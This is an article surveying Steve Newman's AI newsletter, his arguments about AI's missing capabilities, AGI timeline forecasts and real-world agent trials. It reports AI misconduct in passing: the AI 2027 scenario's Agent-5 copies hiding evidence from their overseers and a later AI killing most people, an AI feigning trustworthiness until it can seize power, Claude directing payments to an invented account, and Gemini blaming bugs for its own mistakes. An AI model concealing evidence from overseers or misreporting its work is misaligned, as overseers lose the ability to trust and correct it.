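# Second Thoughts: Steve Newman's newsletter on AI progress and disagreements about AI risk

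## Steve Newman and the first essays on what AI lacks, 2023–2024

*Second Thoughts* is a Substack newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI). Its main writer is Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs. Newman started the newsletter in 2023 as *Am I Stronger Yet?* and renamed it in spring 2025, when he and two partners founded the Golden Gate Institute for AI. He leaves fast reactions to others and describes the newsletter's purpose as bringing together the many opinions that follow a new development and finding the questions that underlie the disagreements.

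Newman built software before he wrote about AI. He learned to program in 1975, worked at Google after Writely, and in 2011 started Scalyr, a data company that the security firm SentinelOne bought in 2021. He left in early 2023. He had also been writing Climateer, a climate change newsletter that is now mostly dormant. His profile at the Roots of Progress Institute, which runs a fellowship for writers on progress, dates his turn to AI to the day in March 2023 when OpenAI announced its model GPT-4. The newsletter's first name plays on the saying that what does not kill you makes you stronger. Newman joked in *About This Blog* that almost half a century of producing bugs had given him plenty of chances to get stronger.

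GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or another stated level of AI will arrive. Some people expect short timelines because of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. In arguments over timelines, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind.

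### What counts as intelligence

In *Beyond the Turing Test* (2023), Newman argued that trying to find out whether a machine can be intelligent teaches people "as much about the question" as about the answer. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until programs won at it by methods that had little to do with it. Newman thought GPT-4 had just shown the same was true of the Advanced Placement biology exam. Five years earlier, almost anyone would have said that a top score required substantial reasoning, but GPT-4's score suggested that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were enough. GPT-4 also made up facts and failed on simple variations of the river-crossing puzzle, so Newman placed it on both sides of the "human-level" line.

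The Turing test could not settle this. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an examiner hold text conversations with a person and a computer and try to tell which was which. Newman objected that a short chat between strangers consists of questions that need little background, which LLMs handle best. Nobody in such a chat can ask how to change a product plan in light of what a competitor announced yesterday.

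Newman proposed judging AI instead by whether it can hold down a job. By this standard, an AI reaches human level at a task when it performs well enough that employers would stop paying people to do it. The comparison is with the people who do that work now, who are usually better at it than the average person. Because job losses show up late, he suggested trial projects as a quicker measure, such as a coding assignment that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. He expected critics to say he was moving the goalposts, and he agreed that he was. He replied that it is hard to know in advance where the goalposts belong, and that there seems to be more than one goal.

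### Four missing capabilities

By April 2024 there were rumours that OpenAI would soon release GPT-5, and Newman published *What To Expect When You're Expecting GPT-5*. He recalled in *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent* (2025) that his key question about the new model was whether it would bring progress toward agentic AI. He defined this as a system that operates independently in the real world and flexibly pursues long-term goals. AutoGPT, an early attempt, had repeatedly asked GPT-4 what to do next, but it got stuck in loops and lost track of its work. Newman thought agents would need "fundamental advances" in memory, exploration, robust reasoning and creative insight. In 2023 he had written that he did not expect bigger versions of the same design, under names like GPT-5 or GPT-7, to amount to anything like AGI.

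Newman begins his case on memory, in *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* (2023), with the example of a broken cable box. Someone who has to be home for the technician tomorrow will remember that they have a meeting at the same time and that a colleague could cover it. They will also remember, without searching for it, that the last technician had trouble parking. At work, the same kind of recall separates a ten-year veteran from a new hire with as much experience elsewhere.

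An LLM in 2023 had four places to keep such facts, and Newman found fault with all of them:

- The model's weights, the connection strengths that training sets, stay fixed afterwards. They hold general knowledge and nothing about the current project.
- The token buffer is the running transcript that the model reads. It grows with every word, and the model cannot edit it. Newman cited a study, *Lost in the Middle*, in which models had most trouble with information in the middle of long inputs.
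- A vector database stores passages outside the model and returns those closest in meaning to a query. Newman doubted that closeness in meaning would pick out the parking problem over the useless fact that the last technician's name was Chip. If the database simply logs a chat, a note to do something also stays there for good beside the later note that it is done.
- Plugins are ordinary software that the model can call. They could manage a to-do list, but only for a model that had somehow learned which commands to issue and when.

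Newman thought AI lacked an equivalent of attention for long-term memory. Attention is the mechanism by which an LLM picks out the earlier words that matter most for the next one, and it is built into the model and trained with it. Long-term memory would need to be too, but it would have to be far more selective, finding a few facts among millions rather than thousands. Newman admitted that he had no practical experience with vector databases, so his doubts about them are an engineer's hunch rather than a measured result.

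Newman uses "exploration" to mean the trial, error and revision that go into any complex work. *Process vs. Product* (2023) traces the gap to the training data, which includes the Sherlock Holmes stories but not how Arthur Conan Doyle worked out the plots, and working code but not the debugging. A person writing a textbook may notice mid-chapter that a concept depends on one planned for later and go back to change the outline, but an LLM of 2023 could only add the next word. Newman asked GPT-4 ten times to multiply 3,523 by 5,573, and it never got the right answer. (He conceded in a footnote that this was a bit unfair, since the way LLMs break up text makes long numbers especially hard for them.) He thought that splitting a big job into steps and giving each to an LLM would not help much, because nobody can list all the steps of a deep task beforehand.

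He saw two ways to teach the process. Developers could record people at work, as Google had done with its programmers' edits, though a log of edits misses the five minutes someone spends leaning back and thinking. Or they could let the model practise and reward it for succeeding. DeepMind had trained its Go program AlphaGo on 30 million moves from expert games and then had it play against itself, judging moves by whether they led to a win. But a novel has no comparable measure of success, and practice gives the model feedback perhaps once per finished task, compared with once per word in next-word training.

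Newman blamed LLMs' weak reasoning on training that treats every word alike. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", writing "capital city" instead of "capital" and writing "Rome" instead of "Paris" are each one-word errors, so matching the style counts as much as getting the fact right. He cited a Microsoft researcher's estimate that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words. This explains why LLMs would sound good before they reasoned well. It is a weaker reason to expect the gap to last, because one word in thirty, out of trillions, is still a very large number of examples to learn from.

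Creative insight is the vaguest of the four, and the 2023 essays address it indirectly. In the memory essay, Newman observed that many ideas are obvious in hindsight because the hard part was recalling the right facts. In his example, an LLM was given a shop's sales, which were flat from October to February except for a bump in December, and told that the shop had run an advertisement early that month. The model attributed the bump to the advertisement and overlooked holiday shopping. *Process vs. Product* discusses the possibility that a future model might write a textbook or invent a better training algorithm by matching patterns in finished work. Newman thought this unlikely because it would mean that people who spend years on a deep problem only remix what others have done.

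### Obstacles that appear late

Newman had already argued in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) that closing a list of known gaps like these four would not necessarily produce AGI, because some problems become apparent only gradually, and progress on them raises the estimate of how much remains. His main example was the self-driving car. Sixteen years after a promising 2007 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, driverless cars had covered millions of miles and were still not ready for general use. A car has to stay in its lane before it can get far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can drive enough miles to encounter a fire crew. Nobody Newman knew of had foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

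He also thought that AI's many successes were all of the same kind. Handwriting recognition, reading comprehension and the bar exam need no background knowledge of a particular workplace, and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without going back to revise. Success at these tasks didn't imply success at other kinds of work, just as winning all four major tennis tournaments doesn't suggest that a player could win cycling's Tour de France. Newman expected AGI to take "decades", while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was then speculating about two or three years.

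*AI is Racing Forward – on a Very Long Road* (November 2024) restated the argument after another year of rapid progress. Amodei was now pointing to 2026 or 2027, while critics said that AI had hit a plateau. Newman disagreed with both. He compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, moving very fast but with a very long way to go. He listed tasks that nobody could yet hand to an AI, including managing a room of third-graders, troubleshooting an underperforming team and writing a tightly plotted novel. He argued that people overlook such tasks when they judge AI because AI cannot even attempt them, so people don't see what makes them difficult. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming. It seems ready to sweep the Games until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate and cannot react to either.

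The possibility of recursive self-improvement did not change Newman's view much. AI was already helping to design Google's chips, and OpenAI was reportedly using its o1 model to produce training data for a successor. But to lead its own development, AI would need creativity and broad competence. It lacked both, and Newman thought people would have to make several breakthroughs before it had them. He called all this suggestive, but not proof.

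### What would count against the argument

If every success uncovers another gap, no success can show that AGI is near, and anyone can name the gap afterwards. Newman gave an example in his 2025 essay, where he noted that he had not thought to ask whether GPT-5 would know how to set priorities, because earlier models were too weak for that to matter. This fits his account of hidden obstacles, but it would fit equally well if new obstacles kept turning up and researchers cleared each one within a year.

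He did commit himself in advance on some points, most firmly on the job test. If employers stopped paying people for a wide range of work because AI did it as well, no newly discovered gap in AI's abilities could justify the claim that AGI was far off. But continued employment is poor evidence that AI can't do the work. As Newman acknowledged, people may keep jobs that AI could do because the law requires a licensed person or because employers are slow to adapt. Some researchers now reject this kind of yardstick altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge University AI centre, describes an article in *Science* that argues against asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. That dispute is about what AI research should aim for, while Newman had the narrower aim of working out when the economic effects would arrive.

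In *Process vs. Product*, Newman named three developments that would prove him wrong about AGI being years away. AI might learn from as little data as people do. Deep pattern-matching on finished work might turn out to be enough. Or LLMs might become able to talk themselves step by step through a complex thought process, perhaps with the help of suitable training examples. He was fairly sceptical of this last possibility, but little more than a year later o1 went a good way toward it by sustaining long chains of reasoning. Newman saw o1 as support for his view because it required a new training method rather than greater scale. He was right about that, but his description of LLMs as a "side track" on the way to human-level intelligence held up less well, since o1 was an LLM with further training.

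The tasks he listed in 2024 can also serve as tests, once it is clear what they measure. One reader of *AI is Racing Forward* objected that most of them show a lack of access rather than intelligence, and that an AI given a team's email and chat history might diagnose the team's troubles better than an average manager. This is easy to test, and if access alone were enough, Newman's examples would be weaker evidence of what AI lacks. The novel is a better test, since a model needs no special access to write one. Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* offers the closest evidence on his textbook example. It reported that, for long non-fiction, models had become only a bit better as writing assistants and still struggled to organise established science and present it well.

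Another reader, who had followed computer chess since the early 1980s, described how its history ended differently from the self-driving car's. At each stage, experts pointed out what the programs lacked. They said that club-level programs only calculated combinations, and that master-level programs made clever moves by luck. Later, strong players said that the programs would never have new ideas. Then faster machines searched deeper and found attacks and defences that grandmasters had ruled out. The critics had been right nearly every time about what the programs lacked, but this didn't help them predict how long the programs would lack it.

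Newman's estimate of "decades" has the same problem. Converting a number of missing breakthroughs into a date also requires knowing how quickly breakthroughs come. For this, the early essays rely on comparisons with driving and the fight against cancer, both chosen because progress was slow. He soon addressed the question directly in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which asks what evidence would distinguish a short timeline from a long one.

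## Why optimists and pessimists disagree: fast and slow futures, 2025

By spring 2025, well-informed estimates of when AI would transform the world differed by a factor of ten. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an exceptional record, had just published *AI 2027* with several co-authors. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in about three years. Around the same time, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two researchers from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, under the title "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman considered both among the best sources on timelines. In *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), he admitted that even after forty years in technology, he could not see how the two projections related.

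Newman approaches such disputes by asking what each side must believe for its forecast to make sense, then looking for evidence on those beliefs. He had already tried this with Kokotajlo in 2023 on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as snewman. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. As a test case, Newman chose a software project that would take a reasonably skilled engineer a week. He argued that it required long-term memory and exploratory work, two of the gaps he had described in his early essays. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would require progress on both, but he already saw progress and thought a few years of tinkering might make the existing workarounds good enough.

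That left them disagreeing about how long two problems would last. Newman doubted that anyone would solve them well by 2027, because there was little training data for trains of thought lasting days or weeks. He also cited Hofstadter's Law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo replied that his timelines already allowed for the law, though perhaps not enough, and that without it his median would be earlier than 2027. Newman would not argue confidently against 2030, a much more cautious position than the "decades" in his essays that year.

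### Two scenarios and a list of signs

Newman published *Are We on the Brink of AGI?* on 6 January 2025 and cross-posted it to LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs that appear. He then described the slowest and fastest futures he could defend.

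In the slow future, companies run short of good training data and bigger models bring smaller gains. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 keep setting records, but only on self-contained problems with clear answers. They therefore speed up only part of a person's work, which limits the overall gain under Amdahl's Law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *p* of someone's work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Speeding up half the work tenfold makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster, and speeding up that half a thousandfold still makes it just under twice as fast. AI researchers face the same limit, so AI only doubles the pace of their search for the next breakthrough. Agents disappoint, and pundits are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone,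 but the overall order of things has not changed drastically.

In the fast scenario, machine-generated training data works well, so computing power can substitute for both scarce text and scarce researchers. AI remains weak at setting research agendas for a while, but it lets people run so many experiments that they stumble on what is missing. Breakthroughs follow in continuous learning, where AI picks up new skills as it works, and in the use of notes and to-do lists. The scenario also requires AI to handle messy problems that can't be separated from their context. Newman had "no clear idea" how that could happen quickly, but he included it because the scenario fails without it.

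Newman reached his date with a rough calculation. One major breakthrough had come in the 22 months from GPT-4 to o3, and AGI needed at least several more, so he expected it to take at least twice as long. Counting 44 months from January 2025 gives September 2028. He found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of that year without unusual luck, so 2028 is the early end of his fast scenario rather than its central estimate. The calculation depends on breakthroughs arriving at a steady rate, which is estimated from a single example.

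Newman thought the best evidence would be how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. He listed signs that they could see:

- Reasoning models keep improving, become reliable in maths and programming, and extend to questions without clear right answers.
- AI can do jobs that don't fit in a chat window, such as drafting a marketing campaign after searching the company's files for past results and brand guidelines.
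- Systems make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick.
- People widely adopt agents that can plan coherently for hours on the open internet or a company network.
- Users find it worth the wait and the cost to give AI longer and longer tasks.
- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts because the AI adapts to the job, as a new employee would.
- A larger model brings a broad advance like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, preferably in 2025.
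- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models.

On a fast path, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

The sign from mathematics has clearly appeared. Newman had named FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, as one to watch. Models reached 94% on it by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted 32% by the end of that year. A footnote in Newman's essay quotes Jack Morris's quip that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis came in November 2026. Agents that work for hours have arrived too, at least in software. They came too late for 2025,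 when Newman was still writing about "the missing agent", but roughly on the fast scenario's schedule.

These results are less useful for telling the two futures apart than they seem, because FrontierMath scores also keep improving in the slow scenario. The progress in agents fits that scenario less well, since agents were supposed to stay poor for years. The most informative sign on the list would be the spread of these abilities to work without clear right answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a machine can check and on open-ended ones. If they are right, that spread has not happened yet.

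Two readers of the LessWrong version used the same method on a question whose answer Newman had thought outsiders could not observe. One gave a 20% chance that by January 2027, AI would make researchers at a company like OpenAI as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The other replied that AI companies are short of computing power and good judgement about experiments, and that they would already have hired more engineers if engineers' time were the constraint. The first reader estimated that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each active a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, roughly an employee's salary, and said the companies would gladly pay for good engineers who worked that fast. They eventually agreed that the cruxes were whether scaling up current methods could automate most of the engineering and whether cheap, fast engineering would greatly speed up the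 research.

### What *AI 2027* has to assume

That argument is also at the centre of *AI 2027*, where AI tools speed up AI research, which produces better tools. By the time superintelligence arrives, research is moving 2,500 times faster than it would without AI, or nearly seven years of progress a day, which Newman rounds up to a decade. About 400,000 copies of a system called Agent-5 work together and withhold damaging evidence from the committee that oversees them. In 2030 a later AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, though the scenario also has a happier ending. The forecasting model behind the scenario gives a significant chance that superintelligence does not arrive before 2100.

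In *When Decades Become Days* (2025), Newman first explained where a factor of 2,500 might come from. AI researchers have plenty of ideas but can't tell in advance which will work, so they train a new model with each change and see whether it is better. Computing power limits how many of these experiments they can run. If AI were ten times better at choosing experiments, learned five times more from each, avoided the bugs that waste half of them, and needed 25 times less computing power, the combined gain would be 2,500-fold (10 × 5 × 2 × 25). Newman thought any one of these improvements would be a remarkable achievement.

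Even if AI could speed up its own development this much, it would also have to become well-rounded. Models had long outperformed the average radiologist at many kinds of image analysis but still weren't ready to do a radiologist's job. Lifland answered that large software projects require fuzzy judgement, such as noticing that an approach isn't working, and that a model that learns this from programming could apply it elsewhere. Newman considered it an open question how well such skills transfer.

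Nearly all of this progress would have to happen inside the laboratory, since there would be no time to learn from customers. Newman's counterexample was Waymo, Google's driverless car project. It rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, and nobody anticipated that its idle cars would crowd in and honk at one another in the middle of the night. An AI that became superhuman at business strategy in a few months would have to do so with little chance to run a business.

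People would also have to start the process without much help from AI. An early milestone in the scenario is a "superhuman coder" that makes progress five times faster. By Amdahl's Law, automating 80% of the work gives a fivefold gain only if the automated part takes no time. Engineers also do much besides writing code, and progress depends on computing power and data as well as people. Newman concluded that a fivefold gain would require either automating far more than 80% of AI research or having AI with better research judgement than the experts.

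The last assumption Newman listed was that basically everything goes right. He cited the Google engineer Jeff Dean's rule that a large computer system generally needs a redesign each time it grows a hundredfold, and noted that research in *AI 2027* speeds up by much more than that. The scenario does allow for unexpected delays, though Newman said the allowance "might or might not be adequate".

A list like this may make the forecast look less likely than it is, because readers may multiply the assumptions' probabilities as if they were independent. The assumptions are related. An AI with excellent research judgement would probably be well-rounded in other ways, and it might find a substitute for experience in the field. Newman didn't multiply probabilities or call any of the assumptions false.

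### Laboratory or real-world use

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, took the opposite position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to become as important as electricity or the internet, but over decades. Newman examined their case in *Lab vs. Life* (2025), subtitled "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?"

"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into invention, innovation (turning an invention into products), adoption, and diffusion (organisations, laws and habits changing to make use of the technology). Each stage depends on the one before, and inventors need lessons from the later stages to improve their work. Newman contrasted two systems. AlphaZero took three hours to become better at chess than any human in history, because it learned by playing against itself. Waymo's project went back twenty years, but its cars still weren't available for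 freeways or snow, because every improvement had to be tested in field trials. If most valuable work is like driving, AI can't advance much faster than people deploy it.

Deployment is slow. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Much of what an AI would need to know about a workplace is a trade secret or has never been written down.

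Newman gave the replies he expected from the fast camp. Earlier technologies forced companies to reorganise jobs around them, whereas a capable enough AI might adapt to the job. Start-ups that ignored the usual caution might beat more cautious companies. And since AI can be copied, even human-level ability could have large effects at the scale of a data centre. He had been wary of this last argument on LessWrong, noting that 1.6 million identical AIs might share the same blind spots and that the world already has eight billion people.

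Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far exceed human ability in most fields. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits everyone, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks weak. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, although giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's interests.

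The two positions differ on these points:

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Where does AI improve? | In experiments and simulations inside the laboratory | In products, through repeated use in the world |
| Do coding skills carry over? | Judgement learned on large projects spreads to other work | Success on tidy problems reveals little about messy ones |
| How far can AI surpass people? | Far beyond the best person at every cognitive task | Not far in most fields, because chance and complexity set the limit |
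| What sets the pace of change? | The speed of AI research | The speed of adoption and diffusion |
| Who makes the decisions? | People hand over more and more of them | People keep specifying and supervising the work |

Newman reduced the slow case to "one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that there is no fast path to an AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people in the loop and not cut corners on safety. He thought history supported Narayanan and Kapoor, but he did not remember the arrival of the personal computer, the internet or the smartphone feeling as big as AI.

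In November 2025 the two camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they confirmed part of this reading by showing that the prediction Newman had picked out was a real crux. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal at all.

The gap between 3 years and 30 soon narrowed a little. Newman noted in 2025 that the *AI 2027* team's best guess had moved slightly later than the story since they first drafted it. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of them placed the scenario at about their 80th percentile for aggressiveness. The same author thought AI at the end of 2027 would more likely than not still produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. The Riemann proof has already overtaken that forecast.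 Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 25%, according to readers who quoted him in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The group issued a new forecasting model in December 2025, as a reader noted in the discussion of the blogger titotal's detailed critique of the original. By mid-2026, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gave better than even odds of AGI by 2035 but called the heads of AI companies too optimistic.

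Todd's scoring of eighteen months of forecasts also favours the faster side. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor had always distrusted benchmark scores, but revenue is harder for them to dismiss because it depends on adoption. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This shows that customers are buying AI faster than expected, but not that they have reorganised their work around it, which is the slow part of diffusion.

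*The missing quadrant* shows how the slow case has changed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They still think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Newman had ended *Lab vs. Life* by advising readers to watch whether capabilities were "speeding to infinity". On this newer view, capabilities could advance very quickly while society changes slowly, so readers would need to watch adoption separately.

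### Danger as a separate question

A fast future need not be disastrous. The two endings of *AI 2027* unfold at a similar pace, and people survive in only one of them. Newman had separated speed from danger in *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, which he wrote in late 2024. He thought the two sides in disputes over AI policy were usually picturing different technologies, although the disputes sound like clashes of values. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology. Opponents of regulation tend to assume that AI won't be that big a deal, while advocates of safety measures tend to assume that it could soon have a massive impact. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a 15% chance that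 an AI capable of enclosing the sun in solar collectors would exist by 2030.

The question most relevant to danger is whether a catastrophe could come without warning. Newman's examples were an engineered pandemic, a war that escalates at machine speed, and an AI that seems trustworthy until it has a chance to seize power. He contrasted two views of SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law. Alexander compared waiting for harm before regulating to neglecting nuclear safety because no plant had yet melted down. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected to regulating a new technology over almost entirely speculative risks, and said he had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for evidence would be too late. Newman traced the disagreement to differing views on whether automated research could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities, whether smaller accidents would come first, how well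 anyone can forecast dangerous capabilities, and whether developers can reliably make advanced AI do what people intend.

Newman wanted evidence on such questions, and on LessWrong he praised the design of a RAND study of whether LLMs help people plan biological attacks. Each team member had up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and the researchers compared people who had an LLM with people who had only the internet.

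Agreeing on the facts would not settle every dispute, though. Alexander and Ball could agree that a disaster without warning had a 2% chance and still disagree about the law, because they might weigh a small risk of catastrophe differently against the harm of slowing a useful technology. Newman acknowledged that some disputes are about values, and that the question of whether AIs deserve rights may never have a factual answer. He said less about how much risk people should accept while the facts are uncertain, as they are for lawmakers.

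Two of his other questions concern who would control a powerful AI. The first is whether rival countries can agree to slow down. *A Narrow Path*, a policy proposal, calls for international oversight to avert extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a three-month lead could be decisive, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement. The second is whether the world is safer with one dominant power or several. Newman thought this depended partly on whether new technology favours attack or defence. Several powers could hold one another in check if defence is easier, but if attack is easier, a single rogue AI could overpower everyone else, and spreading the technology widely would be dangerous.

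Newman's position is clearer from the policies he favours than from any estimate of the odds. In the 2025 announcement he worried about bioterrorism and surveillance states, but also about crippling a useful technology with unnecessary restrictions. He criticised the failure to adopt even basic transparency measures, which would help people judge later what else was needed. The two camps also supported transparency in their joint article. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since called society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

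## From GPT-5 to coding agents: how Newman's view of AI's limits changed, 2025–2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Newman published two essays that month on how far AI still had to go. He had drafted *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* before the launch and saw no reason to change its points afterward. In April 2024, he had listed four capabilities that AI lacked. He still thought something was clearly missing, because there were many things AI couldn't do, but he now admitted that he didn't know what it was. For example, ChatGPT had gained a form of memory and still wasn't AGI.

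### Learning on the job

Most of his candidates involved learning. One was sample efficiency, the ability to learn something new from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and were still learning. Newman attributes the difference to evolution. The human genome holds a few billion bits, so he guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of well-tested decisions, far more than engineers have put into an LLM.

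One reader replied that people really take about fifteen years to learn to drive, counting the childhood that prepares them for it. This weakens the comparison, though LLMs are also prepared, by training on tens of trillions of words of text. A better test is how fast each learns something that its preparation didn't cover. Newman doubted the claim that LLMs do this well when a prompt includes a few examples. He cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a couple of examples. Some models scored well on the first version but still struggled with the second and third. He suspected that examples in a prompt mostly help a model retrieve ideas from its training, though he conceded that models also have little practice with pixelated images.

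He saw something similar in mathematics. On FrontierMath problems, models tended to rely on an obscure theorem or a long calculation instead of finding an elegant solution. Much of a proof's value is the insight that mathematicians gain from finding it. Newman therefore wondered whether AI could solve open problems and still leave people the real work of advancing the field, a question that the Riemann proof makes practical.

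LLMs also can't learn continuously, because their developers freeze them on release. Newman compared an LLM's position to the first day in a new job, when every small task takes research and you have to find out whom to ask. Unlike a person, a model never gets past this stage.

Newman considered two ways around this and doubted both. A model could keep everything about a project in its context window, the text it can read at once, but long contexts are expensive, and a model can't set parts of its memory aside and recall them later as people do. Developers could also have copies of a model learn every job by doing it, then merge what they learn. But training as an accountant and training as a therapist might change the network in incompatible ways, and someone would have to remove what the accountant had learned about its clients.

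Long projects combine these problems. Newman argues that an AI that can finish a 10-minute task may fail at a 20-minute one because longer tasks call for more high-level skills, whereas a robot that can assemble 10 bookshelves can assemble 20. Someone with two months might spend the first two weeks building prototypes, which would make little sense with only one month. Splitting the project into short tasks for separate agents loses what a person learns along the way, such as how the existing code works, a handy trick for testing it, or one of twenty small hints that eventually lead to a different plan. Longer projects also make the feedback from practice, which he had already called sparse in 2023, even sparser. Each attempt gives the model roughly one bit of information, success or failure, so a month-long project gives it one bit a month.

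METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their task time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The horizon for software tasks had doubled about every seven months for over five years, and perhaps every four months more recently. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 73 times longer, or about 6.2 doublings. Models would reach that length around March 2029 at seven months per doubling, or around September 2027 at four. They would still fail half the time, and these projections cover only software tasks.

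Some people expect the doublings to speed up because they think anyone who can manage a one-month project can nearly manage a two-month one. Newman didn't share this intuition, but he acknowledged that evolution may not have made people especially good at month-long projects, in which case AI might overtake them as it did at chess.

Another reader agreed that AGI was a long way off but pointed out that the essay left out recursive self-improvement, which would change the dates above. If faster AI research made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months, the month-long horizon would arrive about ten months sooner.

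### The missing agent

Later that month, *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent* turned from theory to real-world trials of AI. Newman acknowledged that models had improved. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real coding problems, GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. But he thought agents able to pursue long-term goals seemed farther off than they had 16 months earlier.

His first example was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For a month, a company called Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run it, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers. Claude found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk when a customer asked for it. It also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and at one point promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It set prices without checking what the goods cost, and employees talked it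 into discounts and free products. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, who got 25% off, Claude announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

The other trials came from AI Village, a project in which several leading models work more or less continuously on a shared goal while people watch. When the project's organisers told the models to open merchandise shops, Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled for two weeks and blamed software bugs for problems mostly caused by its own misplaced clicks. It emailed a helpdesk and ignored the reply. In another trial, the models had a week to complete as many games as they could. GPT-5 played only Minesweeper, and its moves were probably about as good as random. It spent a day and a half of its five days building a spreadsheet of scores and trying to share it.

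Newman concluded that "robust real-world capability is still years away", but some of the trials support this better than others. GPT-5 apparently couldn't see the Minesweeper board accurately, and Newman himself expected developers to solve narrow problems such as clicking the right button. It matters more that GPT-5 kept playing a game it couldn't see and then spent hours on a pointless spreadsheet. The shop is better evidence because poor vision doesn't explain inventing an account or forgetting a lesson. But it was a single shop, more capable models had come out by the time Newman wrote, and the trials don't show how long such failures would last.

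Andon Labs has since moved on to a larger business. By May 2026 it had an AI-run café in Stockholm, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI agents. The AI was still making odd purchases, including 120 eggs while stocking up in the first week. Giving an AI a café suggests growing confidence in it, but the egg order is similar to what Newman described at the shop.

### Tools that build tools

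Three months after writing that agents were years away, Newman came across programmers who were already getting remarkable results from them. In *Hyperproductivity* (2025), he described a way of working in which people hand their tasks to AI and spend their own time improving the AI tools. Liu Xiaopai, a programmer in Beijing, ran one or two dozen products mostly alone and reported over $1 million a year in profit. To name a new product, he had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generate 10,000 possible web addresses and check which were available while he slept.

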